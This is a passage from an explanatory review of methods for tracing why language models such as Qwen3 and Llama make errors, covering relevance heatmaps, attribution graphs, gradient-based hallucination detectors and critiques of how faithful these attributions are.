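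The heatmap was enough to explain most of the failures on IFEval (instruction following), GAIA2 (agent tasks) and EvalPlus (code). On MATH, many failures remained unexplained even with the graph. In a subset of 57 failures from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH, the heatmap alone explained 34, or 60 percent.

A failure counts as "explained" here if a reader who knew which words should have mattered could see something wrong in the scores. Readers looked for two patterns: *underweighting*, where a relevant token that should have favoured the contrast token did little to help it, and *overweighting*, where an irrelevant token pushed the model towards the error. Of 20 IFEval failures by Qwen3-0.6B, 14 showed only underweighting, one showed only overweighting and five showed both. Underweighting was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks, though overweighting was also frequent on code and agent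 tasks.

The researchers turned off the models' thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, for everything except the agent tasks. As a check, they turned it back on for 21 IFEval failures. Sixteen kept the same label, and underweighting was still the most common pattern.

One coding failure illustrates overweighting. The function must take two numbers, a and b, and return the even digits between them. One example in the prompt puts the larger number first, so the loop has to start from the smaller number. After "for num in range", Qwen3-0.6B writes "(a" instead of "(min", which gives an empty list whenever a is larger than b. The heatmap has a high score on the "(a" in the function's opening line, which the model may have copied. In Qwen3-8B, the same token contributes much less.

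### The forbidden comma

One IFEval prompt asks for a Shakespearean itinerary for a trip to Japan and forbids commas. Qwen3-0.6B begins "In the land of thy golden halls" and then writes a comma. The contrast token is "and".

If a model takes the rule against commas into account, the word "commas" in the prompt should have a negative score, because it should make the model less likely to write a comma. The word's score is clearly negative in Qwen3-4B but isn't negative in Qwen3-0.6B, so Tan and colleagues conclude that the smaller model underweighted the instruction.

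They describe this case differently when they return to it to compare attribution methods. They report that AttnLRP gave high importance to "not allowed" and "commas", while an ordinary gradient gave its highest scores to words like "Japan" and "Shakespearean". This description and the earlier one could both be right if "commas" had a large positive score. The mention of commas would then have made a comma more likely, and "not allowed" would not have reversed the effect.

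That would be a different failure from ignoring the rule, and it might need a different fix. Repeating the rule might help if the model gives it too little weight, but could make things worse if the word "commas" itself encourages commas. In that case, it would be better to phrase the rule without the word. Deleting the rule from the prompt would help tell the two failures apart. If the logit difference stayed the same, the rule was having no effect, and if it fell, the rule was encouraging the comma.

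### "First" instead of angle brackets

In another IFEval case, the heatmap wasn't enough. The prompt asks for two names for a new tonic, each in double angle brackets, and tells the model to repeat the request word for word before answering. Qwen3-0.6B repeats the request, but then writes "First" where it should begin its answer with "<<". The next sentence of the prompt begins with "First", so the model may have kept copying. The logit difference of 5.25 makes "First" about 190 times as probable as "<<".

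The heatmap has a large positive score on "First" in the prompt and substantial negative scores on "<<" and "brackets". So the model had not ignored the required format. The scores show words pulling in both directions but not how one side won, and for that Tan and colleagues turned to the graph:

| Layer | Change in the graph |
|---|---|
| Before 16 | The scores at "First" and "<<" grow at similar rates, with opposite signs |
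| 16 | The score at "<<" jumps in size from 6.72 to 14.0 and overtakes "First", with relevance from earlier words such as "brackets such as" |
| 18, 20 and 23 | "First" passes large amounts of positive relevance to the last position, where the model makes its prediction |
| 22 and 24 | "<<" passes large amounts of negative relevance to the last position |

In total, "First" passes on more than "<<", and the model writes "First".

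The last part of this account nearly restates the error. The relevance scores add up roughly to the logit difference, which is positive in every failure, so the positive contributions were bound to outweigh the negative ones. The graph adds locations, suggesting that attention in layers 18, 20 and 23 carried the decisive information from "First" to the last position. One could test this by blocking attention from the last position to "First" in those three layers and checking whether the model then writes "<<". Tan and colleagues don't report such a test.

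### Why errors in mathematics are harder

In one of the unexplained MATH failures, Qwen3-0.6B has to calculate 1.0175 to the power of 20, which is about 1.415. The model writes "1.4" and then "0" instead of "1".

A heatmap can't help much here. It might show that the digits of 1.0175 and the exponent influenced the choice, but they should influence it. The model probably went wrong in how it combined them, and no word in the prompt corresponds to that step.

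The graph has a similar problem, because opposite influences within one hidden state can cancel out in its score. Tan and colleagues suggest that errors like this need a trace of individual neurons, which they leave to future work. This is plausible, but they haven't shown that a finer trace would explain these cases.

In a second MATH case, nearly all the relevance came from the marker at the start of the sequence and very little from the reasoning written so far. The researchers read this as a bias inside the model that overrode the reasoning. But it could just be the attention sink, and the researchers themselves exclude such markers when scaling the colours of their heatmaps. We would need to see the graph of a similar problem that the model solved to know whether the marker's large share was related to the error.

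### Larger models

Next, Tan and colleagues ran the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 on the IFEval failures of Qwen3-0.6B and compared the logits of the same two tokens. The logit difference fell in most cases, usually below zero, meaning the larger model gave the contrast token the higher logit.

They also divided the relevance among the words that state the constraint, the rest of the task, and the answer so far. In the smallest model, the constraint's total was not negative, so on average it did not support the contrast token. In the two larger models it was clearly negative, and the totals for the other two parts also became more negative. In failures that the larger models corrected, all three parts had negative totals, while in the uncorrected ones the scores hardly changed with model size. The researchers take this as evidence that larger models improve for the right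 reasons rather than by picking up an irrelevant cue.

Part of this result follows from the arithmetic. When the logit difference becomes negative, the total relevance must too, apart from the relevance AttnLRP loses during propagation. A model that reached the right token through an irrelevant cue would also have a negative total. The arithmetic does not determine where the negative relevance falls, so the change in the constraint's score is better evidence than the change in the total.

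There is also a selection effect, because the researchers chose these failures from the smallest model's mistakes. Some of those mistakes will be quirks of that model, so almost any other model, even one of the same size, would do better on them on average (regression to the mean). This affects the comparison between the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models less, since neither was used to pick the cases, and the logit difference often fell further there too. A fuller test would also include prompts that the small model got right and a larger one got wrong.

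A mathematics example gave less consistent results. The researchers averaged the relevance at the last position over all layers for one number theory problem. The average was 0.693 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, −1.288 at 1.7 billion, 0.168 at 4 billion and −0.036 at 8 billion. The researchers describe a shift towards negative values with scale, but the average rises between the 1.7-billion and 4-billion-parameter models.

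### Later training checkpoints

Tan and colleagues followed errors through training using checkpoints (saved versions) of Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open model with seven billion parameters. They collected the model's IFEval failures at step 1,000 of supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers. They then traced the same token pairs in eight later checkpoints from that stage, one from after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and three from reinforcement learning, the final stage.

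The average logit difference fell steadily. Relevance changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, then dropped again between steps 8,000 and 10,000. Both times, the scores for the task description and the answer so far accounted for most of the change, while the constraint's score declined more gradually. Training on preferred and rejected answers then pushed all three parts further towards the contrast token. Reinforcement learning changed them only modestly, perhaps because it mostly targets multi-step reasoning or because earlier training had already fixed many of the failures.

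The selection effect would be strongest at the first drop. The researchers picked prompts that the model failed at step 1,000, so it would probably do better on them at step 2,000 even if training had only changed which prompts it got wrong. The effect is less likely to explain the second drop, which came thousands of steps later. Tracing prompts that the model answered correctly at step 1,000 would show how much of the first drop was real progress.

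### Where relevance gathers

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their layer-by-layer profiles increase "by construction", so the steep rise in the last position's score, described in the previous section, doesn't by itself show that the layers amplified the error.

These profiles cover 21 failures from IFEval, 19 from EvalPlus and 17 from MATH. The paper describes these as all the clean traces from those benchmarks, but the rates it reports elsewhere imply 55, 53 and 37 usable failures, or 145 in total. It doesn't explain the difference. The profiles also include no agent tasks, so they provide no evidence about very long prompts.

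The researchers studied the graphs of 23 of these failures in more detail, none of which the heatmap had explained. At each layer, they split the score at the last position into relevance from the start-of-sequence marker, relevance from other tokens, and a remainder they call "self bias". Self bias was largest in early layers, relevance from other tokens peaked in the middle layers, and the marker's share grew towards the final layers.

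They also looked for the step between neighbouring layers where each part changed most. When failures were grouped by the shape of their profiles, the median location of this step fell between layers 20 and 26 for every part in every group. They therefore recommend aiming repairs at the final six to eight layers.

Qwen3-0.6B has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, and "26" stands for the last step, from layer 26 to layer 27. In the largest group, with 13 failures, this step was the median for two of the three parts. Any relevance still at other positions has to reach the last position within the remaining layers, so we expect large transfers near the end whether the output is right or wrong.

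A useful control would be to run the same analysis on correct answers, comparing the right token with the next most likely one. If the largest changes also fell in layers 20 to 26, those layers would be where this model generally selects a token. Tan and colleagues traced the same 23 cases in larger models, which got some of them right, but they compared how the relevance was divided among its sources, not where it changed most.

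The "self bias" is defined as a remainder, so it includes relevance that AttnLRP loses at the softmax and would also include relevance on any edges that pruning removed. A large remainder in the early layers is therefore weak evidence of a bias in the model.

They suggest that failures the heatmap explains come from middle layers mishandling the context, while those needing a graph come from bias building up in late layers. The data don't support this distinction, because the detailed analysis covered only failures that the heatmap had not explained.

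The attempt to sort the failures into types mostly failed. The profiles fell into three groups: 13 rose more or less steadily, seven rose quickly at first, and three stayed flat before a late rise. Grouping the same failures by where the relevance came from gave groups that matched these no better than chance, with an agreement score of −0.004, where chance would give 0. The researchers conclude that such graphs can't yet be used to sort failures into types automatically.

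### Checking reasoning steps with graphs

Finding out whether wrong answers have a pattern of their own requires comparing them with right answers. Zhao and colleagues did this for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using one graph of learned features for each step of the model's written reasoning.

The steps came from true-or-false expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. For the first two, the researchers kept a step only if a larger model and a computer program agreed on whether it was correct, while for GSM8K they relied on the larger model alone. They also discarded every step after the first mistake in a solution, because it is unclear whether a valid calculation should count as right if it uses a wrong number carried over from the mistake.

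They then summarized each graph as a list of numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly, in which layers, and how densely they were connected. They trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step was wrong, without giving it the meaning of any feature.

The table reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would give 50 percent.

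| Steps from | Number | Wrong | Best other method | Graph classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 126,624 | 0.2% | 58.8% | 75.9% |
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 76.5% | 92.5% |
| GSM8K | 8,737 | 6.6% | 62.6% | 70.2% |

The other methods used either the output probabilities or the hidden states. A classifier that ignored the graphs scored close to 50 percent, so the graphs contain information about errors, but less than one might expect from a score of 92.5 percent, because errors are rare. To catch 95 percent of the arithmetic errors, the method must also flag 37 percent of the correct steps. In a thousand steps, it would flag about 11 real errors and raise 366 false alarms.

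Harder arithmetic expressions produce more errors, so the classifier might have been responding to difficulty rather than to errors. To test this, the researchers compared expressions with the same number of operations, and the graphs still clearly outperformed the other methods.

The shape of the traces seems to matter less than how active and influential their features are. Removing the numbers that describe connections and paths lowered the arithmetic score from 92.5 to 90.9 percent, while removing those for feature activity and influence lowered it to 88.3 percent.

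The pattern also depends heavily on the task. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57 percent on GSM8K, and one trained on true-or-false expressions scored 44 percent, worse than guessing. Training one classifier on all three tasks brought the GSM8K score back up to 70.6 percent. So a classifier can learn several patterns at once, but the study found no general pattern of faulty reasoning.

Even within a task, the wrong steps lay among the right ones when Zhao and colleagues plotted the graphs in two dimensions. Some right steps, however, lay in an area with almost no wrong ones. A graph may therefore be better evidence that a step is right than that it is wrong.

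Unlike the traces of Tan and colleagues, these graphs start at the last token of a finished step rather than at the wrong number or word, so they describe the model's choice of what to write next. The researchers also tried starting at the end of the previous step, before the model had written any of the step in question. The score fell to 86 percent on arithmetic but stayed at 70 percent on GSM8K. A graph from that point can't show how the step went wrong. It may capture the model's choice of what to do next, or only the conditions in which mistakes are likely.

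### Two interventions

In two cases, Zhao and colleagues also changed a feature to see whether the error would disappear. In the first, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied the result by 7 too early and ended with 105 instead of 147. The graph contained a highly active feature associated with multiplication in the last layer. When the researchers set this feature to zero and let the model continue, it added 7 first and reached 147.

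In the second case, the model had to evaluate −(5 + 4 × 9) and answered −42 instead of −41 because it subtracted 41 from −1. The researchers found a multiplication feature in the graph and made it stronger. The model then multiplied 41 by −1 and got the right answer.

Both results show that changing the feature can change the answer, which a classifier's score can't show. But the feature is in the last layer, with no later layers to process it, so setting it to zero may do little more than make the word "Multiply" less likely. Setting it to zero also doesn't explain why the feature became active too early. The researchers don't report what happened when they changed other features by the same amount, or how often the method failed. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

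### Grad Detect

*Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) uses the gradients of the weights to predict hallucinations, which are false answers that a model gives as if they were true. This approach doesn't use the graph and takes less computation.

Their method puts a fixed word such as "Sure" or "Unfortunately" after the question, in place of the model's answer, and computes the loss on that word. It then takes the gradient of this loss with respect to one weight matrix in each layer, the second matrix of the feed-forward sublayer. Beforehand, the researchers average such gradients over questions that the model answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined to answer. For a new question, they measure how similar in direction each layer's gradient is to these averages, and a small classifier makes the prediction from these similarities.

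One paper tested a gradient-based method on 11 models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, using four sets of factual questions. When half the answers were right and half were wrong, the method classified 71 to 78 percent of them correctly. It predicted with 94 to 99 percent accuracy whether the model would decline to answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 86 percent, compared with 80 percent for semantic entropy, which generates ten answers and measures how much their meanings differ, and 76 percent for a classifier trained on hidden states. The paper describes splitting the data into a reference half and a training half but mentions no separate test set, so these figures may be optimistic.

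Kamat and colleagues also report that the last five layers "concentrate over 97%" of the signal that separates right from wrong answers. This sounds as if the errors came from the end of the network. The figure comes from training the classifier on only some of the layers, as in these results for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA:

| Layers used | Accuracy | Share of full accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 76.8% | 100% |
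| Last 5 | 75.7% | 99% |
| Last 10 | 76.3% | 99% |
| First 10 | 75.2% | 98% |
| First 5 | 74.6% | 97% |

By the same measure, the first five layers also have 97 percent of the signal. These shares aren't parts of a whole, and random guessing would already score 65 percent because it is right half the time. The last five layers are more useful than the first five in all 11 models, but only by one or two percentage points. The paper's own detailed analysis describes the signal as broadly distributed.

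Backpropagation makes such an overlap likely. An early matrix's gradient depends on the gradient passed back through all the layers above it, and a late matrix's gradient depends on its input, which is computed by all the layers below it. The same information can therefore appear in both gradients, wherever it started.

Other detectors also use gradients. *Embedding and Gradient Say Wrong* (Hu et al., 2024) combines them with embeddings to estimate how much a model's output changes when the input text is removed. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* tries to catch errors that the model is confident about by adding random noise to the input embeddings and measuring how much the size of the gradient increases. *Gradients with Respect to Semantics Preserving Embeddings Tell the Uncertainty* uses gradients to measure how uncertain a model is about a free-form answer.

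### Why detecting an error doesn't explain it

A detector can predict many errors correctly without identifying which layer failed or why the model wrote "Florida". If a model answers 200 questions about state capitals, 100 phrased around famous cities and 100 around obscure towns, it might get 20 of the first group wrong and 80 of the second. A detector that only checks for obscure towns, predicting an error when it finds one and no error otherwise, will be right 160 times. That is 80 percent, better than Grad Detect's best result.

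Grad Detect could be working partly in this way. It computes gradients from the question and a fixed word, not the answer, so it can only detect something about how the model responds to the question. "Sure" and "Unfortunately" work about equally well as the fixed word. Its prediction would be the same whether the model went on to write "Florida" or "Miami", whereas a contrastive trace would treat those as two different errors. The paper doesn't compare Grad Detect with a classifier that uses only the text of the question, which would be a useful control. Kamat and colleagues leave the causal relationship between gradient patterns and hallucinations to future work.

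A detector can still identify answers or steps worth tracing. But to support a claim about cause, researchers have to change the pattern the detector relies on while the model is running and see whether the answer changes, as Zhao and colleagues did with their two features.

*CausalGaze* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents its detector as causal, but its interventions are of a different kind. The method takes the hidden states and attention weights from one layer of a language model that has already answered a question, and forms them into a graph with tokens as nodes and attention weights as connections. A second network, the detector, uses the graph to predict whether the answer is false.

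For each connection, the researchers multiply the attention weight by the gradient of this detector's loss and take the absolute value. They use the result to strengthen some connections and weaken others before the detector makes its prediction. In one example, this removes the connection from "ideas" to "drugs" in a false answer and keeps the one from "ideas" to "sources" in a true answer. The researchers take the removed connection as a sign that the two words occur together in the training data without a real causal link.

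The editing seems to help the detector. Kong and colleagues tested three models on four datasets and compared the full method with versions that used no gradients, random numbers in place of gradients, or attention weights alone. The full method had the best F1 score, which penalizes both missed errors and false alarms, in 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception was Qwen2-7B on science questions, where it scored 0.828 and attention weights alone scored 0.852. The gain over the best earlier detector, which used the same kind of graph without gradients, varied a lot. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, AUROC rose from 83.9 to 86.8 percent with Qwen2-7B but only from 88.03 to 88.05 percent with Llama 2-7B.

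These scores are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't explain how it computes the detector's loss at test time. The loss depends on a label for whether the answer is true or false, which nobody knows for a new answer. If the calculation used the true label, the size of the gradients could reveal it.

The choice of layer made little difference here either. With Mistral-7B on TruthfulQA, AUROC stayed between 86.7 and 89.9 percent for all five layers tested, from 16 to 32.

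The edits change only the detector's copy of the attention weights, after the language model has finished generating its answer. Removing the connection between "ideas" and "drugs" can therefore change the detector's output but not the answer. Testing whether that connection caused the false answer would require weakening it inside the language model as it generates the answer.

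## When does a trace point to the wrong tokens?

A gradient measures only the effect of very small changes, so it can give a very poor estimate of what the model would have done if a word were removed, especially inside attention.

### Saturated attention

In an invented example, an attention head at the end of the Tampa prompt gives a raw score of 6 to "Tampa" and 0 to "capital". It copies a value of 2 from "Tampa" and −1 from "capital". Softmax turns the scores into weights of 0.9975 and 0.0025, so the head's output $o$ is 0.9975 × 2 − 0.0025 × 1 = 1.99. If $a_j$ is a token's raw score, $s_j$ its weight and $v_j$ its value, the derivative of the output is

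$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial a_j} = s_j\,(v_j - o)$$

For "Tampa" this is only about 0.007. Yet masking "Tampa" sends all the attention to "capital" and moves the output from 1.99 to −1.

The same problem occurs with a milder change. If the raw score for "Tampa" drops from 6 to 0, the two words share the attention equally and the output falls by 1.49, to 0.5. Gradient × input predicts a fall of 0.04, and AttnLRP, which halves relevance at products, gives the raw score a relevance of 0.02.

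"Tampa" would still score highly, because the head copied a value from it. But if the word "state" had made the head attend to "Tampa", "state" would score almost zero in the trace.

Kramár and colleagues found this problem in Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, when they compared attribution patching with the measured effect of patching each component. Attribution patching gave low ranks to many queries and keys with large effects, often where patching changed the attention weights a lot. Their 2024 method, AtP\*, recalculates the softmax exactly with the new query or key and uses the gradient only from the attention weights onwards. In the example, lowering the raw score to 0 changes the two weights by −0.4975 and +0.4975. Multiplying these changes by the values 2 and −1 and adding the results gives −1.49, which is exactly right. Correcting all queries and keys takes less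 computation than two forward passes, but like other patching methods, AtP\* needs a reference prompt.

### Redundant tokens

The derivative is also close to zero when several tokens supply the same information. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a head with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three tokens whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If we remove the first token's raw score, softmax moves its weight to the second token, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. The same happens if we remove only the second, but if we remove both, the output falls to 0.

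This could happen in a prompt that mentions Tampa twice. Each mention's value equals the output, so $v_j - o$ is zero and neither mention gets any credit for attracting the head's attention. Masking one mention at a time wouldn't reveal the mistake either, though a single masking did in the saturated example.

Edin and colleagues checked whether real models behave this way. They took heads in which several tokens contributed to the output and removed the two largest raw scores, first separately and then together. Removing both together usually had a larger effect than the sum of the two separate effects. They measured the effect at the head itself, so that later layers couldn't compensate.

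The method GIM (gradient interaction modifications) changes only the backward pass, in three ways. Like AttnLRP, it holds the normalisation divisor constant and halves gradients at products. Its new step recalculates the attention weights after dividing the raw scores by 2, which makes the weights more even.

Suppose the three raw scores are 4, 4 and 0, again with values of 1, 1 and 0. The ordinary weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, and the derivative for the first token is 0.0045. Halving the scores changes the weights to 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063, and the same formula then gives 0.030, more than six times as much. The result is larger because the flatter weights give more weight to the third token, which has a different value. If its value were also 1, the derivative would be zero with either set of weights.

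The researchers tested GIM on seven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and six sets of texts. One measure was *comprehensiveness*, the average fall in the model's output, as a share of the original, while they replace the highest-scoring tokens with spaces one after another. Removing tokens cumulatively helps with redundancy, because a method that ranks both mentions of Tampa highly will soon remove both. On a set of Twitter messages, the results were:

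| Model | Gradient × input | AttnLRP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

In most rows, AttnLRP achieves nearly all of the improvement over gradient × input, so the new softmax step seems to add little. With Qwen2.5-1.5B on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, GIM scored worse than AttnLRP (0.51 against 0.61). The researchers suspect that this model's unusually large gradients caused this but couldn't confirm it. They also acknowledge that flattening the weights changes the backward pass in several ways, so the gains may not come from handling redundancy better.

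When two tokens are redundant, removing either one alone changes nothing, so it is debatable whether they should get credit. Edin and colleagues argue that they should, using an analogy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment and either shot would have killed him, both are responsible. They say a component that starts contributing only after another is removed should get no credit. This seems a reasonable account of what produced the output, but it means that deleting a high-scoring token may do nothing to fix the error.

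### Attention sinks

Softmax makes attention weights sum to 1, so when nothing in the prompt is useful to an attention head, the weight still has to go somewhere. It often goes to marker tokens, called attention sinks, which can then get very large relevance scores. Such a score may be accurate, in that removing the marker would change the output a lot. But the same marker appears in every prompt, including those the model answers correctly, so its presence can't explain why the model failed on this one.

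Tan and colleagues leave these markers out of the heatmap's colour scale, which makes the words readable but hides how much the words matter in total. Suppose the logit difference is 10, the marker has a relevance of 9 and the strongest word has 0.8. That word appears in full red, as it would if the logit difference were 1 and the word accounted for most of it. Showing the marker's score next to the heatmap would avoid the confusion.

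### Cancellation

When later layers undo most of a component's direct contribution, as in the two-block model from earlier, a small error in estimating either the direct or the indirect effect can cause a large relative error in the total. Suppose the true direct effect is 10 and the true indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10 percent, giving −9.9, the estimated total is 0.1, and the component looks a tenth as important as it is.

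Kramár and colleagues deal with this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, recomputing every score each time, and averaging the absolute values. In the two-block model, stopping the gradient at block 2 gives block 1 a score of 1, its direct contribution, instead of 0.25, its total effect. They highlight three components whose estimates improved the most. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, as we would expect if cancellation had hidden them. The third had no direct effect, so its improvement needs another explanation.

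The procedure requires an extra backward pass for every layer. Averaging absolute values also discards the sign, so we can find a component that an ordinary trace missed but can't determine whether it made the error more or less likely.

### Estimates for large changes

Attribution patching is also inaccurate when the reference activation is far from the original. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) measured its accuracy on sentences like "Then, John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". In the reference prompt, the two names swap roles. The paper compared the estimated effects with the effects of actually patching the activations, using 100 such pairs of prompts and eight models. For the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation between the two was 0.006, so the estimates did not predict the actual effects.

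The researchers' correction, relevance patching, replaces the ordinary gradient with the modified one from LRP and again multiplies it by the difference between the two activations. It raised the correlation to 0.956 and needs no extra forward or backward passes. The gains were also large for the residual stream, but smaller for attention outputs. The researchers attribute the original failure in the residual stream to large activations and normalisation.

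The modified gradient isn't always more accurate than the ordinary gradient. When $h_0$ goes from 2 to 1 in the one-number model, $\Delta$ changes by −3.9. The modified gradient predicts −3.6 and the ordinary gradient predicts −4.2, so both are off by 0.3. The modified gradient is exact when $h_0$ goes all the way to 0, because it is the average slope over that range. Relevance patching therefore depends on this average slope predicting changes better than the local slope, as it clearly did in these models.

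Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also hold the attention weights constant, as CP-LRP does, so in the saturated example above, relevance patching would assign zero relevance to the raw score. A correlation of 0.956 is possible even if every estimate is half the true value. Every prompt came from a template with an obvious matching reference, which few real failures have.

### Masking the highest-scoring tokens

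For a simpler check on real failures, Tan and colleagues randomly chose 60 from their four benchmarks and ranked the input tokens by how much of the error each method attributed to them. They then masked tokens from the top of each ranking until the error token was no longer the model's top prediction.

| Method | Average tokens masked | Errors flipped |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
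| Plain gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

This is decent evidence that the two LRP methods find tokens on which the error depends. The difference between them is small and may be due to chance, since there are 60 cases and no published margin of error. The plain gradient is at a disadvantage if it is a gradient norm, as the paper's description suggests. A norm has no sign, so some of the top tokens will have supported the contrast token, and masking those should strengthen the error. The comparison also lacks a random ranking, so we don't know how many tokens one would have to mask if they were chosen at random.

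Tan and colleagues call the last column the "fix rate", but flipping an error doesn't always produce the right answer. If we mask "Tampa" in the Tampa question, the model will probably stop writing "Florida", but it will also lose the information it needs to answer "Tallahassee". A stricter test would count a success only when the contrast token became the model's top prediction, or when the model went on to complete the task.

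Masking also creates inputs unlike those the model was trained on, so the model may respond to the unusual prompt as well as to the missing word. It can change the contributions of other tokens too. In the softmax example, masking "Tampa" lowers the output by 2.99, but "Tampa" had contributed only 2.00. The rest of the drop comes from "capital", which had contributed almost nothing until masking shifted the head's attention to it. A trace that gave "Tampa" a score of 2.00 would correctly measure its contribution to the original run but understate the effect of masking it.

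Masking the tokens that supported the error also can't test underweighting, the study's most common diagnosis, because the underweighted word has a score near zero or of the wrong sign. Testing that diagnosis for the forbidden comma would mean giving the word "commas" more influence inside the model and checking whether the model still writes the comma.

Tan and colleagues also measured how concentrated the scores were. The ten strongest ordinary tokens held 52 percent of the total for AttnLRP, 51 percent for CP-LRP and 44 percent for the gradient. Concentrated scores are easier to read, but a method could do very well on this measure by putting the whole total on one wrong token.

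### Removing tokens at random

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, used a test that also covers tokens lower in the ranking. In each trial, they removed each part of the input with a probability of one half. They then checked whether the summed scores of the remaining parts predicted the probability of the model's original answer. With two redundant mentions of Tampa, a quarter of the trials remove both, so the test can detect an influence that masking one mention at a time would miss.

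They compared a gradient norm with a method they call AT2, which adds up attention weights after learning how much each attention head should count. Learning this takes 32 random removals on each of 2,000 training examples, or about 64,000 forward passes per model. On models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, AT2 consistently beat the gradient norm, both in this test and in one that removed the five highest-scoring parts. Once trained, it also took less than an eighth as long as a backward pass.

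AT2 has an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of removals used in the test. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also didn't include AttnLRP or any other signed gradient method. Still, the result is a good reason not to use gradient norms to rank words by how much the answer depends on them.

### Tests with a known answer

Another way to avoid the problems of masking is to use sentences where we already know which word should matter. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* does this with about 29,000 real sentences. In "The officers that love the skater smile", the verb must agree with "officers". Each method explains the logit difference between "smile" and "smiles", and the table gives the percentage of sentences where the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

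| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 70.5 | 88.4 |
| CP-LRP | 68.8 | 73.8 | 69.0 |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 86.7 | 69.0 |
| Gradient norm | 77.5 | 59.2 | 28.3 |
| Gradient × input | 29.2 | 26.2 | 36.5 |
| Random scores | 8.0 | 27.7 | 24.1 |

ALTI-Logit follows each layer's contributions to the final logit and, like CP-LRP, treats attention weights as constants. It was the best method on GPT-2 but far behind AttnLRP on Llama. The gradient norm tied for first place on BERT but was barely better than random on Llama, and gradient × input was slightly worse than random on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues found similar patterns in larger models from the same families and can't yet explain them. Because a method that works well on one model may work badly on another, it makes sense to run a test like this before tracing errors in a new model.

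Both methods did poorly on a second test, which checked the signs of their scores. A method was right about a token if it gave the subject a positive score or any other word a score of zero or below. Random scores are right half the time. On Llama-3.2-1B, gradient × input was right for 51 percent of tokens and AttnLRP for only 38 percent, so AttnLRP must have given positive scores to many words that weren't the subject. The researchers attribute these results to the test, since other words may legitimately support the right verb form. Even so, a pale red word in an AttnLRP heatmap is weak evidence that the word mattered.

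Arras and colleagues included only sentences where the model chose the right verb form, because it presumably used the subject in those cases. When a model writes "smiles" after "officers", we know from grammar which word should have determined the verb, but not which word did. We have to assume that a method that finds the responsible word when the model is right also finds it when the model is wrong.

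Other tests look inside the model. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues keep only the highest-scoring components, replace all the others with their average activations and measure how much of the behaviour survives:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{L(C) - L(\emptyset)}{L(M) - L(\emptyset)}$$

Here $L$ measures the behaviour, such as a preference for the right verb, $C$ is the set of components kept, $M$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is the model with every component set to its average. A value of 1 means the chosen components are enough by themselves. On subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, relevance patching did about as well as ten-point integrated gradients, which needs several times as many passes.

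Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built a larger comparison of this kind, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It covers several models and tasks, including arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and tests component sets of many sizes. The best methods either estimate effects from gradients or learn by trial which connections to keep. This supports using gradients to find important components, but the tasks are short and have matching reference prompts.

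### Can the same tokens reproduce the error?

Masking tests whether an error depends on certain tokens. In *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025) tested whether certain tokens are enough to reproduce the error in other prompts. In one example, GPT-4o was asked to summarise a paper from its web address and instead described the much more famous paper that introduced the training method Adam. Fragments of the address were enough to make the model mention Adam again, even when random text surrounded them.

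To find such triggers, the researchers generate 512 variants of the prompt by replacing random tokens with similar ones. They look for the single tokens that most raise the chance of the false statement, then extend the best candidates one token at a time. The tokens in a trigger don't have to be next to each other.

They compared this search with methods that score tokens separately. Each method chose half the tokens in the prompt. The researchers then filled the gaps in four different ways, from random tokens to text written by another model, and counted how often the false statement returned. These are averages over seven kinds of task:

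| Method | Llama 70B | Olmo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Search for triggers | 46.5% | 42.5% |
| Gradient SHAP | 19.2% | 27.5% |
| Attention weights | 19.8% | 24.0% |
| LIME | 15.9% | 19.1% |

Gradient SHAP is similar to integrated gradients but averages over random baselines, and LIME fits a simple model to the effects of removing tokens. The search had a clear advantage because its target was nearly the same as what the test measured. The other methods explain one output in one prompt, and a word can be decisive in that prompt without having the same effect in others. Sun and colleagues didn't test any form of LRP or a contrast between two tokens.

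The comparison still shows why a heatmap shouldn't be read as a list of general triggers. Someone can start with a contrastive trace to find out why the model failed on this prompt, but predicting which other prompts will fail requires trying the suspected words in those prompts. Even the best half-prompts from the search brought the false statement back less than half the time.

### Do people read the same trace in the same way?

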